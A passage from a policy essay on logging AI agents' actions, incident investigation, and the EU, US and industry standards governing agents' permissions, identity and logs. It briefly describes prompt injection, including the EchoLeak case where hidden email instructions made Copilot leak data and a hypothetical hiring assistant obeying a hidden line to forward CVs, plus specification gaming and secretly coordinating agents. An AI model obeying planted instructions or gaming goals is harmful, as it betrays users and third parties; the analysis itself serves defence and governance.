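Suppose applicant A-117 challenges the rejection and a data-protection authority obtains the log. The investigator traces the rejection email back through the ranking to entry 512. The hash of the data sent matches the applicant's real skills and experience, so the assistant sent the right details. The mistake probably happened at the scoring service, which can look up the request by the number on the receipt. If the service's log shows that it scored someone else's CV under that number, the investigator has found the error.

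That is far more than the investigator could learn from the employer's folder of sent mail. But the scoring service may have kept no log, and then the investigator would know only that it returned 41. The hash wouldn't help, because nobody can recreate the data from it. The investigator can use it only to confirm that a saved copy is genuine.

The investigator also has to find out whether the applicant would have been rejected even with the correct score, by running the ranking again with that score, the same model and the other 199 applications. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) therefore proposes that incident reports include the exact model and system versions, plus settings such as the random seed, a number that helps reproduce a model's choices. The sample entry leaves out the seed, so the investigator would have to repeat the ranking many times.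 If the applicant got an interview in 30 of 100 runs, they lost a chance of an interview because of the mistake, which is harder to compensate than the loss of a certain interview.

The log may never have contained some of the evidence. The entry doesn't show whether the recruiter looked at the score, and a web page the assistant read may have changed since. Ezell and colleagues add that recordings of an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

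### The lack of a general duty to keep such logs

Chu's survey of 116 papers finds no legal requirement for logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's steps. Article 12 of the AI Act does require high-risk systems to record events automatically, so Chu goes too far in saying that the Act doesn't require logging of agents' actions. But Chu is right about the lack of detail, because, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them. The draft standards on logging that Nannini and colleagues list may supply some of this detail.

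Chu argues that companies won't log their agents' actions voluntarily, because the company that runs an agent pays for the log while much of the harm from not having one falls on people outside the company. Chu compares this to the software industry before companies started listing the components of their products, and expects that regulators will have to step in. Nobody has yet validated the list of fields that Chu proposes for the log.

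### What full logs and lasting identifiers expose

A log that contained the answers to all of the investigator's questions would hold personal data on 200 applicants and the recruiter. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper that Chan also co-wrote, warns that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about agents may become almost equivalent to information about their users. It adds that agents may be easier to monitor than people because the company that runs them can see all their inputs and outputs. Governments or companies could abuse that access.

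Identifiers create a similar risk. If an agent keeps the same ID across services, those services could share records and track it from a pharmacy to a bank, much as advertisers track people with cookies. The identity provider could do this alone because it handles every login. Attackers who obtained a leaked list of the websites an agent visits most often would also know where to plant prompt injections.

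One way to protect users' privacy is to record less. In the watch mode that Feng and colleagues describe, OpenAI's agents stop taking screenshots on sensitive sites, such as those of banks. This protects the user's account details but leaves less evidence of what the agent did on the sites where a mistake could do the most harm.

Redaction keeps the log and removes the personal details. *aiAuthZ* stores those details in encrypted fields and erases them after a set period. The hashes don't depend on the encrypted fields, so the chain can still be verified. The employer could then prove that the assistant rejected someone on 3 March, but not what it had read about them. The remaining hashes can still reveal personal details. If a log replaced a score between 0 and 100 with an ordinary hash, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. Mixing in a secret random number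 before hashing prevents this.

Short retention limits how much a leak can expose. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Some approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. If a candidate asks for their data ten days after a rejection and the employer takes the full month it is normally allowed, a 30-day log will be gone before the answer arrives. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer when an incident needs further investigation, and a candidate's complaint could trigger that extension. But a bias against one group may become visible only after several hiring rounds, when the early logs no longer exist.

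With separate custody, no single organisation holds all the records. The vendor could keep the assistant's log, the scoring service its own requests, and an intermediary the names behind the IDs. *Visibility into AI Agents* would also give different people different levels of access. A researcher might see only totals, while a regulator could get identifiable records after showing a compelling need. Separate custody slows investigations, and they fail if one custodian has lost its records.

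Having an outside custodian keep the records can also make omissions easier to detect, provided the custodian sees the agent's actual traffic. If it stores only what the vendor submits, the vendor can still leave things out. For the hiring inbox, a reasonable compromise would be an independent company that records the destination and time of every message but not its contents. Its record would show an email to an unknown address but not whose CV was attached.

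Agents could also use a different ID with each service, or prove only the facts that a service needs, such as that a real person is responsible for them. Either method makes tracking harder, but also makes it harder to notice when one agent causes trouble on several services, which was one reason for having IDs. An intermediary could record which IDs belong to the same agent and reveal this only for an investigation, though everyone would then have to trust the intermediary.

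### Using the records after an incident

Ezell and colleagues want to use such records to find out why agents fail, as aviation investigators do after accidents and near misses. They apply their method to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the problem, but outsiders can't tell from the public reports whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning. To judge whether the fix was adequate, they would also need documentation of Copilot's defences before and after it.

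Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into the system's design, the circumstances, and errors in how the agent handled the task. In the hiring inbox, a missing email filter would be a design problem, the applicant's hidden instruction would be a circumstance, and obeying it would be an error by the assistant. Each suggests a different remedy, and an investigator with only the forwarded email couldn't tell which was needed most.

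Public incident databases rarely have this information because they depend on news stories and voluntary reports. Under the proposal, an incident report would include a redacted log, the versions involved, and a description of each tool and what it let the agent do. Developers and the companies that run agents would keep the full records for investigators who asked. For severe incidents, they might also have to let investigators replay events on the original system.

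There is no secure shared system for exchanging such records, and regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them. Companies are also unsure how the records would affect their liability, which discourages them from documenting much. The law could discourage them further. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's Code of Practice that asked developers to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a developer with poor logs would have less to hand over, as with disclosure under the Product Liability Directive. Regulators could remove this advantage by specifying, before any incident, which records developers must keep.

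## The standards bodies writing rules for agents

EU lawmakers seldom specify such records themselves. The AI Act leaves the contents of a log entry to standards bodies, where engineers, lawyers and other specialists agree on technical documents. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but these documents will influence how vendors handle an agent's permissions, accounts and logs, and some have legal effects.

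### How a voluntary document gains force

The European Commission can ask one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard that supports a law. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities therefore bear the burden of disproving compliance.

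Suppose the hiring assistant follows a harmonised cybersecurity standard, and a hidden line in an email still makes it forward 199 CVs. An authority acting under the AI Act would have to show that the assistant fell short of Article 15 even though it followed the standard. If the assistant hadn't followed the standard, the vendor would have to prove compliance some other way. This presumption of compliance covers only the legal requirements that an annex to the standard maps to its clauses. It doesn't protect the vendor or the employer from the GDPR.

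In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a vendor can ignore every recommendation and still claim to follow the standard.

The US has no general equivalent of this presumption, but standards can become binding there through government purchasing. Federal agencies and many of their suppliers must apply security controls from a catalogue written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Private contracts can have a similar effect. For example, shops that take card payments follow the card industry's security standard because their contracts require it.

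Courts may also treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and neither did many other tugs at the time. The court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available precaution. A written standard can help a claimant show that a precaution was available.

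This matters for agents because a vendor that only matched its competitors might still be careless. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covered 30 agents and found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

Some laws give legal protection to companies that follow a standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. An Ohio employer whose AI agent leaked CVs might be able to use this defence.

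### Quality management, the first finished European standard

CEN and CENELEC write the AI Act standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. More than 1,000 experts have contributed, according to Nannini and colleagues. A draft has the prefix "prEN", and a finished European standard has "EN".

JTC 21 has finished EN 18286, one of the main standards for high-risk systems. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

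EN 18286 has changed fairly little for agents so far, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard would require the hiring assistant's vendor to list every legal requirement that applies to the assistant, choose a way to meet each one, and monitor the product after selling it, which could catch drift in the assistant's behaviour. But the standard covers the vendor's organisation and doesn't set the assistant's permissions. Even a vendor with excellent procedures would have no presumption that the assistant itself was secure or that a person could oversee it.

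Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It isn't a substitute, because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's. Nannini and colleagues explain that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation, while EN 18286 deals with risks to people outside it. If the assistant wrongly rejects a candidate, ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on the vendor's possible losses and EN 18286 on the candidate's.

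### Risk management without a risk limit

CEN's draft on risk management, *prEN 18228* (2026), supports Article 9 and describes how a provider should identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. The risks include those to fundamental rights, which product standards don't usually cover. Nannini and colleagues add that the provider must consider the system's autonomy and how far its behaviour adapts during use. The hiring assistant's vendor therefore couldn't assess it as if it only ranked CVs.

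DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels. One vendor could accept hidden instructions distorting one ranking in 1,000, another could accept one in 50, and both could follow the standard. Leaving the level open is practical, because a single limit could hardly suit both a hiring tool and a medical device. But the law doesn't set a level either, so the hardest question is left to the vendor. It is also debatable whether following a standard with no limit can create a presumption that the vendor's own limit is acceptable.

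The draft has moved slowly. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis that counted over 400 requests to reconsider parts of it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that JTC 21 finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission with a revised scope. National bodies began collecting public comments in May 2026, and the German comment period on a bilingual version did not end until 11 November.

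### Logging and human oversight

In January 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split these subjects into separate parts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, covers only logging. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists parts on transparency and human oversight, and lists all three as under development.

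Splitting the draft may speed up the logging part, but logging and oversight depend on each other for agents. The recruiter can't oversee the hiring assistant without a record of its actions, and that record is more useful if it shows what the recruiter approved.

Nannini and colleagues set out what providers would need to document for Article 14 to work with agents. The list includes the agent's type of reasoning, its level of autonomy, whether it keeps learning, how oversight affects that learning, and the consequences of taking or not taking an action. For example, a candidate may miss an interview if the assistant waits for approval over a long weekend, so the vendor has to design for delay as well as error. These are the researchers' inferences from the Act, and the final standard may differ.

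### Cybersecurity around the model

CEN's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), comes closest to regulating the execution environment. Its stated subject is organisational and technical measures to secure high-risk AI systems throughout their life. Nannini and colleagues understand it to include access control and the management of an agent's privileges. They say the January working draft gave the example of an email agent that should be allowed to read messages but not to send or delete them, and described open-ended code execution as a risk.

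That example would help a vendor whose agent summarises email. It helps the hiring assistant's vendor less, because that agent has to send replies. A useful standard would also have to cover permissions that depend on the recipient, the attachment or a person's approval.

The draft went out for public comment in May 2026 and has no legal effect yet. Nannini and colleagues point out that much of the best research on attacks against agents appeared too late for the January version. The public comment period was a chance to add it.

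### Why The Future Society expected the drafts to fall short

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, concluded in a report on agents that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues quote this judgment. Two of its staff, Gardhouse and Oueslati, later explained in Tech Policy Press what they thought was missing. They want the Commission to make sure that JTC 21 deals with agents explicitly, and they put three questions first:

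- How can people oversee an autonomous agent in the way the Act requires?
- What is appropriate data management for an agent that keeps collecting personal data in different settings?
- How do accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks that have no clear right answer?

The standards bodies are working on oversight, so they may answer the first question. The second question has no obvious place in their programme, because the draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, focuses on data used in development, as does the Act's data-governance article.

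The third question also looks likely to stay open. The supporting standards on measurement cover language processing, computer vision, and tasks such as classification and recommendation. They could help a vendor test the parts of hiring that have a correct answer, but none of them is about fifty-step tasks.

Nannini and colleagues cite work by Schroeder de Witt on two further risks that arise when agents interact: attacks that spread from one agent to another, and agents that seem harmless separately but coordinate in secret. A standard that tests one system at a time would probably miss both. Overall, The Future Society's prediction is reasonably sound on data and accuracy but weaker on security, where the committee has at least considered an agent's access to tools.

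The committee's timetable leaves limited room for additions. The drafts were so late that in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let six of them skip the usual second vote and go straight to publication if they passed the vote at the public comment stage. The aim was to finish by the end of 2026. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who also co-wrote the paper on agents with Nannini, describes heated disputes among the experts about working methods and participation, and a tension between speed and technical quality.

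The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, so there is less reason to rush. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, JTC 21 would have to finish the other standards by about the start of September 2027 for vendors to have the presumption of conformity when the duties begin. Vendors would also want time to change their products before that date.

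### ETSI and the missing standard for AI products

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, works on AI security in general. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. Following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but a customer could require it in a contract.

ETSI is also writing 17 Cyber Resilience Act standards for particular products, such as operating systems, browsers and routers. Nannini and colleagues find that none covers AI products. ETSI excluded browsers with AI agents from its browser standard. A company that sells such a browser must therefore assess it against general security standards written for conventional software, and deal separately with threats such as prompt injection.

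ETSI's exclusion of browsers with agents is surprising, because such a browser can read a hostile web page and act in the user's accounts within the same minute. ETSI may have had a good reason, since rules for ordinary browsers would fit an agent badly, but the exclusion leaves the riskier product with less specific guidance.

Work under the Cyber Resilience Act is also at an early stage. The first European standard to support the law came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

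### International standards

SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC, is the international committee for AI standards. Its documents have no automatic effect in EU law, but European bodies can adopt them, and companies that sell in many countries often prefer them.

Its most relevant project for agents is probably ISO/IEC 24970, on logging. It specifies how an AI system should record events for audits and traceability, and JTC 21 plans to use it to support its own logging standard. If the two standards are compatible, a vendor could keep one kind of log for Europe and other markets. For the applicant whose score belonged to someone else, much would depend on whether the log has to record each tool call and its authorization, or only the system's main inputs and outputs.

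Nannini and colleagues describe several other SC 42 documents that bear on agents:

- ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on AI security, including prompt injection and agents that gain extra privileges through a chain of tools. It contains no testable requirements, so nobody can prove compliance with it.
- ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight. It assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, which doesn't describe several agents passing work to each other.
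- ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess an AI system's effects on people. If one agent hands work to another, the people affected by the second agent may not appear in the first one's assessment.
- ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, and SC 42 is amending it, with a definition of "agent" expected.

The definition could help companies tell which systems their contracts cover. A company may currently have one contract that covers "agentic systems" and another that covers "AI systems with tool use", with no agreement on whether a chatbot that searches the web is either.

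SC 42, ETSI and JTC 21 address many of the same security issues, and nobody has published an official comparison of their requirements. A vendor that follows ISO/IEC 27090 abroad and the European standard at home has to work out which measures count towards both. Large companies have staff for this, but small ones may have to hire a consultant.

### The American initiative

On 17 February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, launched a programme specifically for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

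- helping industry to develop agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols for agents
- researching agent security and identity

The announcement presents trust and compatibility as the main problem, because companies may be slow to adopt agents if people doubt their reliability or the agents can't work with each other's systems. It also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These aims overlap with safety, since few companies would give an insecure agent access to their bank account, but they overlap less with the safety of people who never chose to use the agent, such as the 200 applicants.

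NIST began by requesting information on agent security. The request, open until 9 March, covered prompt injection, data poisoning and specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of a goal but misses its point. For example, an assistant told to clear an inbox might delete every message. NIST also asked how companies can limit and monitor what a deployed agent can reach, so the inquiry included the execution environment from the beginning.

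A separate concept paper on identity and authorisation was open for comment until 2 April. It discusses how to apply existing login and permission standards to agents, so that an organisation can tell an agent's actions from a person's. NIST also planned sessions, starting in April, to hear what was stopping particular sectors from adopting AI, with a focus on agents.

NIST's control overlays may end up with more legal force than either of these. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's existing catalogue and adapts them to one kind of technology. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The catalogue already contains least privilege and audit logs, so an overlay mostly has to explain how to apply them when a model chooses the next step. Federal agencies must already use the catalogue, so they could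 adopt the overlays without a new law and require their suppliers to do the same, though a private employer would have no duty to use them.

### What protocols allow and what they require

A protocol is a common format that lets different companies' software work together. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, in November 2024. In December 2025, it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. As a result, no single AI company formally owns the format, although companies still write most of it.

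A protocol can make a safeguard possible without making anyone use it. MCP's version of November 2025 illustrates this well.

| Safeguard | What MCP makes possible | What MCP requires |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who is calling | A tool can demand an access token | Nothing, because authorisation is optional |
| Limiting stolen or misused tokens | A token can name the tool it is for | A tool that uses MCP's authorisation must reject tokens meant for others |
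| Warning about dangerous tools | A tool can carry a label such as "read-only" or "destructive" | The agent's software must distrust labels from untrusted suppliers |
| Human approval | The software can show each call to a person first | Nothing, because approval is only a "should" |

According to its specification, MCP can't enforce its own security principles. The hiring assistant could therefore use MCP correctly and still send 200 CVs to a scoring service without asking anyone. Even a "must" in the specification binds only those who want to claim they follow the protocol, unless a contract or law refers to it.

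Protocols in general have this limitation, not just MCP. A protocol that required a person to approve every call would be impractical for simple tasks such as checking the weather, so someone who knows what the agent is for has to decide which calls need approval.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, addresses identity through its OAuth standards, which govern how one program gets limited access to another. A 2020 extension lets a token name both the person whose authority is being used and the program that is acting. The mail provider could use such a token to tell the recruiter from the assistant. A token can also list earlier programs in the chain, but under the standard, services must ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. The list is therefore useful to an investigator afterwards but doesn't stop a request that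 came through a suspicious route.

An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites. A shop could then recognise a particular company's agent and treat it accordingly, but an agent could still omit the signature and look like an ordinary browser. Much of the IETF's other material on agents consists of individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no official standing. A vendor that advertises support for an "IETF draft" may therefore be advertising its own proposal.

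The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a format for digital credentials that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. An employer could use such a credential to certify what its agent may do. A W3C community group is discussing how agents should find and identify each other, but documents from such groups aren't W3C standards.

The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used standard for logging in to one website with an account from another. Its 2025 paper on agent identity described how agents impersonate their users. It found that existing methods work fairly well for an agent inside one company, but less well when agents cross company boundaries, run for long periods or pass authority to each other. The hiring assistant crosses such a boundary when it contacts the scoring service.

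### A list of risks from practitioners

In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the top ten security risks for agents. The first is attackers redirecting an agent's goal, followed by misuse of tools and abuse of identities and privileges. Other entries include poisoned memory, failures that spread between agents, and people trusting an agent too much. Most of these could happen in the hiring inbox.

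Nannini and colleagues note that reviewers from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI research institute, looked at the list. They add that it favours controls at the point of execution over controls inside the model. The European security draft and Singapore's framework similarly emphasise permissions.

The list has no legal force, but it may influence the law. The GDPR's security duty refers to the state of the art, and an employer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a risk on a well-known public list. A list of risks is easier to produce than a standard, though, because a standard must also define how much protection is enough.

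### Whether industry is writing its own rules

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the Commission should make the process more open and balanced. It wanted the public to see the minutes of meetings and to know who employs the experts and which clients the consultants represent.

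The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and that the Commission can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements. The Commission gives these standards their legal effect, but when the group had earlier asked for the affiliations of the experts writing them, the Commission's digital department said it held no documents showing those affiliations.

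The Commission has other means of control. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one it has cited.

The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards, but the Ombudsman noted in April that the Court hadn't decided whether this extends to minutes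 or lists of participants. Drafts can also be expensive, with DIN charging at least €173.40 for its bilingual draft on risk management.

The usual reply to the complaint is that most people who understand agents work for the companies that build them. There is much truth in this. Legislators left prompt injection out of the AI Act's list of attacks, while practitioners put the redirection of an agent's goal at the top of theirs. A committee without developers might well produce rules that nobody could implement.

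But expertise justifies the industry's influence over some decisions better than others. Developers are well placed to say how a log can reveal tampering, but knowing how models work gives nobody special authority to decide how many good applicants an assistant may wrongly reject. The risk management draft leaves that number to the vendor, so on this point the industry's influence comes as much from the draft's omissions as from its text.

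Other groups do take part. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, says its experts contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains developments in several committees to help more people join the work. Taking part is difficult because drafting takes years of meetings. An EU-backed programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts in information technology, or roughly €8,000 each. That can cover travel and some time, but a large company can pay someone to attend full-time.

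Openness alone wouldn't correct this imbalance. The IETF publishes its drafts and discussions for free and lets anyone join, yet company employees do much of the work there too. In October 2026, the Commission proposed to speed up European standard-setting and increase the representation of smaller companies (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). This would make the committees less dependent on the largest companies, but the added members would still represent companies. Publishing the experts' employers and the minutes would take little effort and wouldn't drive away any expertise that the committees should want to keep.

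### Who covers what

The table compares the main documents. Memory gets the least attention. OWASP names it as a target, but none of these documents is mainly about it.

| Body | Document | Part of the environment | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC | EN 18286, quality management | The provider's procedures, including monitoring after sale | Presumption of compliance with Article 17 | In force since October 2026 |
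| CEN-CENELEC | prEN 18228, risk management | The system as a whole, including its autonomy | Presumption once cited | Draft, after public comment |
| CEN-CENELEC | prEN 18229, Parts 1 and 3 | Logs and human approvals | Presumption once cited | Drafts, with Part 1 sent for comment in May |
| CEN-CENELEC | prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Permissions and access to tools | Presumption once cited | Draft, after public comment |
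| ETSI | EN 304 223, AI security | Models and the software around them | Voluntary | Published |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Logs | Voluntary, but supports the European standard | Draft at the start of 2026 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 27090, AI security | Tools and permissions | Guidance only | Final draft registered in March 2026 |
| NIST | Control overlays for agents | Permissions, accounts and logs | Could bind federal agencies and suppliers | Proposed in August 2025 |
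| NIST | Concept paper on agent identity | Accounts and permissions | None | Comments closed in April 2026 |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Model Context Protocol | Connections to tools | None without a contract or law | In use |
| IETF | OAuth and Web Bot Auth | Accounts and requests to websites | None without a contract or law | OAuth in use, Web Bot Auth in development |
| W3C | Verifiable credentials | Proof of identity and authority | None without a contract or law | Current version published in May 2025 |
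| OpenID Foundation | Paper on agent identity | Accounts and delegation | None | Published in October 2025 |
| OWASP | Top ten risks for agents | Tools, permissions and memory | None, but may inform the state of the art | Published in December 2025 |
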